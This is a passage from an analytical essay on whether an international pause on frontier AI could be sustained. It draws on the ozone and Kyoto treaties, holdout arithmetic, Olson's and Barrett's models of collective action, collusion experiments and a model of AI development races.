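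If the United States had acted alone, it would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. In the EPA's projections, American cuts reduced the loss in 2050 from 15.7 per cent to 10.4 per cent. By 2100, growing emissions elsewhere would have erased almost all of this benefit, and the loss would have been 49 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If all parties complied, it would have been only 1.2 per cent. But the delay would have spared many Americans from cancer at little cost. The estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so acting alone would have been worthwhile even if that estimate was far too high.

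Similar figures influenced the decision at the time. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls. An American official involved in the talks called the study a major break in the administration's internal dispute.

The estimate of $325 billion for Kyoto assumes that industrialised countries could trade emission permits with one another. The cost would fall to $91 billion with worldwide trading, still more than seven times the benefit, and rise to $852 billion with no trading. The benefits were small because the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, according to Nordhaus and Boyer. It required modest cuts from industrialised countries and none from developing countries. The figure of zero for acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

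Other estimates differed widely. An early analysis by the Clinton administration put the increase in an average family's energy bill at $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the annual cost per household at $2,700. For the world as a whole, Nordhaus and Boyer found that Kyoto's costs exceeded its benefits. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) found that the benefits exceeded the costs, provided that countries made their cuts in the cheapest way. Sunstein argues that American politicians saw Montreal as a good bargain and Kyoto as a bad one, though he does not endorse any particular set of figures. Senate votes support his argument. The Senate voted 80–2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, and 95–0 in 1997 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

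The estimates show that Kyoto was a bad bargain for the United States, but they don't show that stopping climate change would be. Sunstein believes that a well-designed climate agreement that included developing countries would benefit the world.

### Whether concentration created the incentives

The EPA's figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of the number of countries from the effect of their incentives. On those figures, American cuts would have paid for themselves if they had secured 0.6 per cent of the benefit of the full treaty. They secured 38 per cent, partly because the United States used so much of the world's CFCs. But even a country that used a very small share would have gained by acting alone if it had faced the same costs and health risks. Under Kyoto, the United States would have lost even if every party had complied. The number of countries was not decisive in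 either case, which supports Sunstein.

The number of companies is harder to dismiss as a factor, because the low cost of the Montreal cuts depended on finding substitutes. A small group of large companies could afford the research. The eight producers shared toxicity tests, hoping to have results in five years instead of six or seven. They also expected to sell the substitutes themselves, which Barrett lists among the unusually favourable conditions of the ozone case. If thousands of small workshops had made CFCs, most of them would probably have lost their business to whoever developed the replacements, and would have had good reason to resist. The nearest parallel in AI is the hardwired pause's inference-only chip, which today's chipmakers could sell instead of training chips.

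Having few producers also made the rules easier to enforce. EPA (1992) gave each company that had made or imported the chemicals a shrinking allowance, based on its past production or imports. The agency could limit the supply of chemicals for millions of refrigerators by monitoring a list of companies. The trade rules worked best where customs officers could identify the goods. Negotiators had also planned to ban products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronic parts cleaned with the chemicals. Experts advised that this ban was impractical, and the parties never adopted it.

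In a related objection, Magraw (2008) replies to Sunstein that he underestimates how many more activities cause climate change and how many more measures it would take to deal with them. A treaty covering all those activities would cost more and be harder to police, even if every government wanted it to succeed.

Concentration helped the opponents of the ozone rules for more than a decade. ICI had great influence over the British government, which valued the foreign currency that CFC exports earned, and Britain helped lead European opposition to controls. By 1990 ICI had recognised that substitutes could be a good business, and Britain had changed its position. Concentration gave a few large companies the power to delay an agreement or speed it up, and how they used that power depended on what they expected to earn.

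Barrett himself regards concentration as an advantage. His pamphlet proposes a separate climate agreement for aluminium because ten companies made more than half of the world's output and used only two smelting technologies. But concentration has not been enough to produce many such treaties. In a January 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Barrett and others were still calling for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

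### Illegal production in eastern China

A treaty that suits governments can still leave individual companies with a reason to cheat. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably producing CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

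The following year Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

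The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese government responded with inspections and tighter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their average for 2008–2012. Much of the remaining emissions comes from old foam and equipment.

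The atmospheric studies could not establish how many plants had made the CFC-11. Whatever the number, emissions fell sharply once the Chinese government acted, within about a year of the first study. The government did not have to rely on the plants' own incentives. Finding the breach took about six years, which was tolerable because extra CFC-11 damages the ozone layer gradually. The same delay would be more serious if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

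### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a better test of the incentives view, because two treaties have covered them. They replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol counted them towards each country's overall emissions target. Barrett wrote in 2009 that this had limited them "very little if at all", and suggested dealing with them through the Montreal Protocol or a similar new treaty.

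In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, and by 2025 more than 160 countries had ratified it, including China, India and the United States. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Its supporters included Honeywell, as well as Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business. Both companies sold newer coolants that could replace HFCs.

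A fairly small number of chemical companies made HFCs under both treaties, so the number of makers cannot explain why the second attracted more support. The incentives had changed, because poorer countries could receive payments from Montreal's fund, and from 2033 parties may not trade HFCs with countries that stay out. But negotiators could offer these terms partly because they were dealing with a single family of chemicals from an industry they already knew. No comparable agreement covers carbon dioxide, which comes from far more activities.

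The amendment will gradually reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent. Industrialised countries are due to complete their cuts in 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 2024 and will make their first cut, of 10 per cent, in 2029. India and several other hot countries have until 2028 to begin the freeze.

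## The case that one holdout is enough and that central control is too costly

The Kigali Amendment can succeed even though India need not begin its freeze until 2028, because a country that keeps using HFCs adds only its own emissions. Sceptics think a halt to frontier AI would be far more fragile. If a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, a single holdout could cause the outcome the others stopped work to prevent. Sceptics also doubt that anyone could rule out holdouts without so much central control that the control itself would be dangerous.

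In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation to slow AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### How the chance of a holdout grows

Suppose that each actor able to build dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead during a halt, whatever the others do. The chance that all N actors hold back is then 0.95^N, so the chance of at least one holdout is 1 − 0.95^N. This is about 14 per cent with three actors, 40 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred.

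| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 3 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5 per cent | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 20 per cent | 49% | 89% | almost 100% |

*Chance that at least one actor goes ahead.*

By the same arithmetic, a halt is easier to maintain while few actors are capable of going ahead. If three actors each have a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, there is an 86 per cent chance that none of them will. To keep the overall risk at 10 per cent, each of three actors could have a 3.5 per cent chance of going ahead, but each of a hundred could have only a 0.1 per cent chance.

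The length of a halt matters as much as the number of actors. In the figures above, 5 per cent is each actor's chance of going ahead at any point during the halt. If each of three actors instead had a 5 per cent chance every year, the chance of at least one holdout within ten years would be 79 per cent.

These calculations assume that the actors decide independently, but real governments and firms watch one another. If they all rely on the same evidence, they will tend to make the same choice, and their number will matter less. If they always make the same choice, the risk stays at 5 per cent however many there are. Fear of a rival, however, makes actors more likely to go ahead. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb,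 so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

A holdout also has to succeed before the others can respond. In April 2023 John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that breaches of an AI moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. He wrote that uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have countless legitimate uses. His argument holds for small models, but a developer can't easily obtain or hide the 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI used for its latest model.

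The damage a holdout does depends on the purpose of the halt. If a country that produces 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions carries on while every other country stops, the world still eliminates 98 per cent of emissions, leaving aside any that move to the holdout. Some harms from AI are similar. If governments stopped new models to protect jobs, one small developer that continued would put only some of those jobs at risk. The holdout argument applies in full only when a single system could cause a catastrophe or give its owner a decisive advantage. Amodei allows for this in his first essay on the subject, where he writes that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that defection would not be "militarily existential".

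A leader can also pause while a known rival continues and still keep its lead, as long as the pause is shorter than that lead. In Astral Codex Ten's example, Western developers two years ahead of China could stop for just under two years. The leads are now much shorter. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Automated research could shorten the safe period further. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a rival whose AI could do all its research might make several months' progress during another company's one-month pause. Astral Codex Ten adds that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced one would give the lead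 to less careful developers.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning actor can become a holdout. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some important step alone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, each member has some probability p of wrongly approving it. With N members whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before. The most optimistic member therefore determines whether the step is taken, even if most members judge correctly.

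In one of their examples, members' errors in judging the step's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step's true value is −1. Each member then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50 per cent with four members and 58 per cent with five.

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost one degree. No single country could achieve that by cutting its own emissions. Climate policy can therefore involve both kinds of problem, since cutting emissions takes many countries and releasing particles takes only one.

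The people able to act may be hard to list in advance. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

AI developers differ from the members of this imaginary group in at least two ways. They read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent, and ten developers create fewer than ten separate chances of a mistake. But they also expect to profit from going ahead, a motive the model leaves out, and this makes a holdout more likely.

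The result also depends on members acting on their first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that a rational member would realise that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably saw reasons not to. The post considers 15 members whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time. If they all followed those impressions, at least one would take a harmful step 99 per cent of the time. Rational members with a favourable impression would go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, that reduces the chance of a harmful step to about 43 per cent, and a majority vote would reduce it to less than 2 per cent.

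A vote helps only if the losers accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues mention a hypothetical country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They also cite a real success from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February, but that was less than a year, and no treaty on AI could rely on a single scientific community.

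The same problem can prevent an agreement from starting. If a treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 40 per cent chance of never taking effect. Starting with two countries, as the MIRI researchers propose, would reduce that risk to about 10 per cent but leave more potential holdouts outside the agreement.

### The technological completion conjecture

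Even if governments prevented every holdout for decades, they might only delay AI. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. He reasons that general advances in knowledge and instruments make neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough to develop them.

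If only AI research were halted, other science would continue, so the conjecture's condition would still hold. Progress in mathematics, brain science and ordinary computing could gradually make advanced AI easier to build, even if nobody worked on it directly. The conjecture then implies that somebody would eventually be able to build it.

But the conjecture includes no date, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability without using it. He also describes two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have. A permanent halt to AI would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a halt is impossible would be circular. Most of the plans described earlier, including the MIRI agreement, need only a long delay.

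### The power to control advanced chips

Preventing holdouts requires someone with the power to stop them. A narrow supply chain makes this easier, but it also lets whoever controls a chokepoint decide who has access to AI.

Some critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think that a body governing all advanced chips would be more dangerous. It would have intrusive inspection powers and control a resource on which much of the economy depended. A government that gained control of it could use it to make its own rule permanent. These critics also reject the comparison with nuclear power. Inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring electricity users, but they might have to examine what people do with AI chips to distinguish the many legitimate uses from forbidden ones.

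Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law. As Freedom Bunker reports, he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a group could avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting its tallest member decide everything, but would then have no protection against that member's mistakes. A single authority over chips would likewise prevent many separate errors but make everyone depend on its judgement.

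### The objection that a freeze favours the leaders

In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, smaller firms objected that it would protect those companies from competition. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in particular to a "privately coordinated" slowdown. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals might have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

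In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Regulation could favour large firms even without a freeze. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. He argued that a large lab with one family of models could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that those costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use. According to the story, small models also carry risks, especially when people can download and modify them, so exempting them would leave a gap.

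The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares the plan to the regulation of American railways. Once railways had to publish their rates, cartel members could no longer secretly undercut one another. Inspections might similarly show each AI lab that no rival was spending heavily to overtake it, so the labs could cut their own spending on new models.

### How these objections could produce holdouts

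Even if the critics are wrong about the effects of a halt, their objections give firms and governments reasons to oppose one. A company that is six months behind has more to lose from a freeze than the leader does, and a government that has invested in such a company may prefer to stay outside the agreement. A government that distrusts the inspectors may hide data centres that break no rules, for fear that its rivals will learn its secrets. Other countries could not easily tell those hidden data centres from a secret training project.

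Stricter controls can increase the risk they are meant to reduce, because alienating one actor can outweigh better compliance by all the others. As an invented example, suppose that ten actors each have a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, so the risk that at least one does is 40 per cent. Tighter inspections lower the chance to 2 per cent for nine of them but alienate the tenth, raising its chance to 50 per cent. The overall risk then rises to 58 per cent.

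Opponents can also act before a halt begins. Within days of Amodei's first essay, four customers filed an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down. Ya Libnan reports that by early December 2026 the United States had no new AI laws in response to the essay. The objections from smaller firms are one possible reason. Another is that President Trump opposed a slowdown. WKAR reports that he called fears of AI endangering humanity overblown and wrote that only China was happy about it.

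### Replies to the objections

Supporters of a slowdown reply that people would still have today's models, and 80,000 Hours adds that businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Continued access would protect customers better than competitors. Bellamy worries that people would keep using the leader's model while his institute could not build a better one.

A limit that applied equally to everyone would partly meet that concern. If governments banned only models more capable than today's best, firms that were behind could catch up to the limit while the leaders waited. But the MIRI agreement would cap training well below the level of current frontier models, which would prevent smaller firms from catching up by training large models of their own.

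Governments could also restrict how the leaders used their position, as the Mint article on the hardwired pause suggests. They might, for example, require firms with approved models to offer every customer the same terms. Legislation would also answer Frosst's complaint about private coordination, though not Sacks's about the cost of compliance. Amodei now wants binding rules for the whole industry, and he requested a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety.

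Inference-only chips would reduce the need to watch users, since inspectors would not have to check for training. The danger of concentrated power is harder to remove. If the chips also blocked unapproved models, whoever granted approval would decide which models people could run. An agreement between rival governments might prevent either from gaining sole control, although the two could still cooperate to exclude everyone else. Avoiding a halt would not keep power dispersed either. Karpf describes the present race among a handful of largely unregulated companies as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

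## Whether smaller groups find it easier to agree and to keep an agreement

The chance that at least one actor defies a halt rises with the number of actors, even if group size has no effect on how each one behaves. Many economists think members of a small group also have better reasons to cooperate. The best-known argument for this view is in Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Later models and experiments support it only in part, and some support the opposite view.

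### Olson's argument for small groups

Olson wrote about collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group if they benefit anyone. An army, for example, protects even the citizens who paid nothing towards it, so each citizen would prefer the others to pay. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself by voluntary contributions, however patriotic its citizens. A halt to a dangerous technology is also a collective good, because it protects even those who gave up nothing.

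In a small enough group, one member may gain by paying for the whole good. Olson's condition is F > C/V, where V is the value of the good to the whole group, C is its cost and F is the fraction of the value that goes to that member. Suppose a good is worth 100 to a group and costs 20. If the group has four equal members, each receives 25 and would gain by paying the full 20 alone. With ten equal members, each receives only 10, so none would pay alone.

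The ten might still agree to pay 2 each, but Olson thinks theory cannot predict whether they will. If one of them stopped paying, the others would notice the extra cost and might stop too, which gives each a reason to keep paying. In a group of a thousand, nobody would notice if one member stopped. Olson concludes that such a group will provide nothing unless someone forces the members to contribute or rewards them separately for it. Larger groups also cost more to organise.

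The number of members matters less when they benefit unequally. Suppose an action costs 20 and brings a group of ten a total benefit of 100. A member that received 40 of the 100 would gain even if it paid the full cost itself, and the other nine could benefit without paying. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The United States was in a similar position on ozone, since cutting CFCs was worthwhile for it whatever other countries did.

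In many halts, unlike in national defence, a holdout can take what the others give up. Olson's closest case is a group of firms that agree to produce less to raise their price. A firm that stays out can keep expanding its sales at the higher price until it has taken all the benefit. The agreement therefore usually needs every firm, and any one of them can demand most of the gain in return for joining. An AI company that kept training new models while its competitors stopped could take their customers in the same way. When there are few rivals, each one's consent is worth more, so a small group isn't necessarily easier to unite. Olson acknowledges that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands, as they might for a company short of chips.

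### How a few producers can organise against a halt

Olson used the same theory to explain why industries lobby so effectively. Most industries contain few enough firms for each to gain noticeably from a joint campaign. An index of organisations lobbying the US Congress in the late 1940s listed 1,247 groups, of which 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. By contrast, only 6 per cent of American drivers belonged to the American Automobile Association.

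A halt could produce the same imbalance. Suppose it costs each of five firms $10 billion and is worth $500 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $150 billion, three times what the firms lose. Each firm would still find it worthwhile to spend millions opposing the halt, while few people would spend even an afternoon supporting it, since one person's effort would hardly change the result. So although a halt is easier to enforce when a few firms control the supply, their opposition can make it harder to enact.

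Olson thought industries had this advantage mainly on narrow questions such as tariffs, where their opponents were unorganised. On broad national questions they faced trade unions and other large organisations, and American business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and new welfare laws. AI companies would probably have more influence over the details of chip rules than over a national debate about whether to halt AI.

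Other scholars dispute that large groups are weak. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that large groups have more resources and more potential contributors. The economists Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that the effect of group size depends on how quickly the burden of lobbying rises with effort. If each member's burden rises with the square of the effort, or faster, larger groups are more effective even when the members divide the prize among themselves. If the burden equals the square of the effort, one person who supplies 100 units bears a burden of 10,000, whereas ten people who split that effort equally bear a combined burden of 1,000.

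### How many countries would sign

No higher authority can make governments join a treaty or stay in one. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied the ozone treaty, has asked how many countries would cooperate under those conditions. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) uses two models of the problem, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) gives a simpler version with exact results.

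In the simplest case, each of N identical countries chooses whether to continue a harmful activity or abstain. Abstaining costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Because c is greater than b but less than N × b, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by continuing, but all would be better off if everyone abstained. The countries that sign the treaty decide together whether to abstain, and Barrett assumes they keep their word.

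Suppose b is 1 and c is 2.5. If two signatories abstained, each would receive 2 and give up 2.5, so both would prefer to carry on with the technology. If three abstained, each would receive 3 and give up 2.5, a net gain of 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop abstaining and the country that left would lose its 0.5, so none of the three has a reason to leave.

A fourth signatory would have a reason to leave. As a member, it would receive 4 and lose 2.5 by abstaining, a net gain of 1.5. If it left, the other three would still gain by abstaining, so it would receive 3 and lose nothing. In general, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than c/b, where c is what a country loses by abstaining and b is the benefit each abstention gives every country. Here that number is three, which is every country in a world of three. In a world of 190, the other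 187 benefit without abstaining, and the treaty achieves less than 2 per cent of the possible gain. If the countries chose one after another, the first 187 would all refuse, knowing that the last three would have to sign.

The model sets no fixed limit on the size of a treaty. If c were 149 and b were still 1, all 150 countries would sign, because the treaty would bring its members no gain until the last one joined. But each country would gain only 1, for a total of 150. If c were 2.5, full cooperation would be worth about 22,000 in total, but only three countries would sign. Barrett concludes that a treaty can secure full cooperation among many countries only when they have little to gain from it. He notes that linking a treaty to trade, as the ozone treaty did, can sometimes overcome this problem.

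### When a breach ends the agreement

Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can make its cooperation depend on what the others have done. Suppose all N countries agree to abstain every year until one cheats, and then to resume the activity for good. A country that cheats saves c − b in the first year. In every later year, it loses the Nb − c it would have gained from cooperation.

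Whether cheating pays depends on how much the country cares about the future. Let w be the weight it gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's, so that a w of 0.75 means that next year's count three quarters as much. With Barrett's payoffs, cheating does not pay if

w ≥ (c − b) / ((N − 1)b)

With b at 1 and c at 2.5, three countries need a weight of at least 0.75, while 190 countries need only about 0.008. By this measure, the agreement is much easier to keep in the larger group. A country that cheats saves 1.5 in either group, but then loses 0.5 a year in the group of three and 187.5 a year in the group of 190.

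Barrett doubts that countries would carry out such a threat, because after a breach they would all be better off forgiving the cheat and starting again. He looks for a punishment that the other countries would want to impose, and has the cheat make amends by abstaining alone for a time while the others carry on. Each of the others then receives 1 a year. In a group of three, forgiving the cheat at once would bring them only 0.5 each, so they punish it. In a group of 190, forgiving would bring them 187.5 each, so they forgive, and a country that expects this can cheat safely. With these numbers, at most three countries can sustain full cooperation, as in the version where they choose only once.

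| Countries | Stable number of signatories | Weight on the future needed if any breach ends cooperation | Others' yearly payoff from punishing | Others' yearly payoff from forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.17 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 190 | 3 | 0.008 | 1 | 187.5 |

*Barrett's model with b = 1 and c = 2.5.*

The condition on w also assumes that everyone learns of a breach within a year. If detection took five years, a cheat could save 1.5 in each of those years before the others responded, and three countries would need a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.75. A small group has fewer members to watch and may catch a cheat sooner. But detection in a large group would have to be very slow to cancel the advantage this formula gives it, since 190 countries that took five years to detect a breach would still need a weight of only 0.38.

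A more important assumption is that b stays the same as the group grows. This fits a harm that reaches everyone, such as damage to the ozone layer, where one country's restraint protects each additional country without reducing the protection of the others. If each country's restraint were instead worth a fixed total of 3, shared equally among the members, the weight needed would rise with the number of countries, from 0.75 for three to 0.83 for 190. Olson's point about shrinking shares would then hold.

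Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model people who contribute repeatedly to a shared good but are sometimes unable to do so. In their model, adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate when the group is fairly small and weakens it when the group is fairly large.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 subjects, mostly students at two American universities, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, every student divided tokens between a private account and a group account. A token earned its owner one cent in the private account, or earned every member of the group less than that, usually 0.30 or 0.75 cents, in the group account. Each student therefore earned most by contributing nothing, although the group earned most if everyone contributed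 everything. In most of the experiments, a round lasted several days and the students earned extra marks for their course instead of cash.

*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible result than groups of 4 and 10 when each member received 0.30 cents per token. At 0.75 cents, group size made no significant difference. The finding contradicts the strongest reading of Olson, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom says became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

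But the larger groups also had more to gain. When each member received 0.30 cents per contributed token, one token earned a group of 4 a total of 1.2 cents and a group of 100 a total of 30 cents. The experiment therefore resembles the version of Barrett's model in which b stays the same as numbers grow. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had already found that larger groups did worse if each member's return fell as the group grew. The evidence on very large groups is also limited, because the 1994 study included only six groups of 100.

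In a different kind of experiment, the result depends on the group's least cooperative member. For *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose whole numbers from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but a player earned less by choosing a number above the lowest. If everyone chose 7, nobody could gain by changing their own number, and the same was true if everyone chose 1, though that paid everyone less. In the large groups the lowest choice soon fell to 1, whereas pairs who kept the same partner usually reached 7.

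A halt would resemble this game if every government believed that a superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, including its builder. No government would then want to cheat, but each might continue development for fear that another would. A smaller group would help, because each government would have fewer others to worry about.

Experiments on collusion more closely resemble a halt in which participants can gain by cheating. The sellers earn the most together if all of them restrict their output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five sellers. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for sellers who each pursue their own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and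 some competed almost as fiercely as sellers in a market with very many firms.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later studies, which mostly found the same pattern, at least when the sellers could not talk to each other. Time also seems to matter. In one experiment that ran for 1,200 rounds, groups of two and three competed hard at first but slowly learned to collude. Governments can talk and may deal with each other for decades, so four or five of them might cooperate better than the same number of sellers who cannot talk.

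### How extra competitors affect a race

If developers fail to agree, their number can affect how dangerous the resulting race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

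The teams' behaviour depends on how much they mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the second-best team will take any risk to win, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the second-best team would not want to win by taking bigger risks.

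More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by a third on average, while the best of five leads the next by only a sixth. The chance of disaster then rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five, though these figures are high because they assume the greatest possible enmity between the teams. Armstrong and his colleagues find that extra teams add most to the danger when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

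They also find, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for a halt that relies on inspections, because if the agreement collapsed after inspectors had shown each side how advanced its rivals were, the race that followed might be more reckless than it would have been without inspections. Teams in the model cannot choose to stop, so it does not show whether two teams would agree to a halt more readily than five.

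### Applying the results to governments

Both main versions of Barrett's model imply that two countries can always sustain full cooperation, as long as each prefers joint restraint to joint continuation. This is encouraging for a halt led by the United States and China, but it applies only while no third country can do the same work. The MIRI researchers estimate that this period would probably last no more than a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt elsewhere.

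Barrett's model also treats countries as identical, while real ones differ greatly in size and wealth. By Olson's reasoning, inequality could make a halt easier, because a very large country might gain enough to pay others to join. It could also make one harder if the largest country expected to win the race. Barrett warns against applying the model directly to companies. If the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract that courts will enforce, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. If the law forbids it, they may be unable to negotiate openly. Antitrust law could therefore matter more than the number of AI companies.

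The experiments help show how people respond to group size when the rewards are known. They cannot show how many governments would be too many for a halt, because a student risks a few cents or marks and answers to nobody, while a government has to consider voters, companies and armed forces. Experimenters also tell subjects what each choice will earn, whereas governments disagree about the dangers of AI and therefore about the value of b. If c is 2.5, a government that valued each country's restraint at 3 would stop even if no other country did, while one that valued it at 0.5 would see no gain in a treaty with fewer than six members.

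## What happened when governments cut off a concentrated input

Unlike students in an experiment, drug traffickers and weapons programmes can look for another supplier. Four historical cases show how much this matters. Methaqualone pills, methamphetamine, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons all depended on an input that few companies made. The cases differ in how many suppliers there were, what governments cut off, what replaced it and how long the effect lasted.

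### Methaqualone

In the mid-1960s American doctors began prescribing methaqualone, under the brand name Quaalude, as a sleeping pill they thought less addictive than older ones. By the late 1970s many people, especially teenagers, were taking it with alcohol to get high, and some died. In 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked Quaalude second only to marijuana in illegal use, according to *the quaalude lesson*, published by the American documentary series Frontline. The agency estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the world's methaqualone went to the illegal trade.

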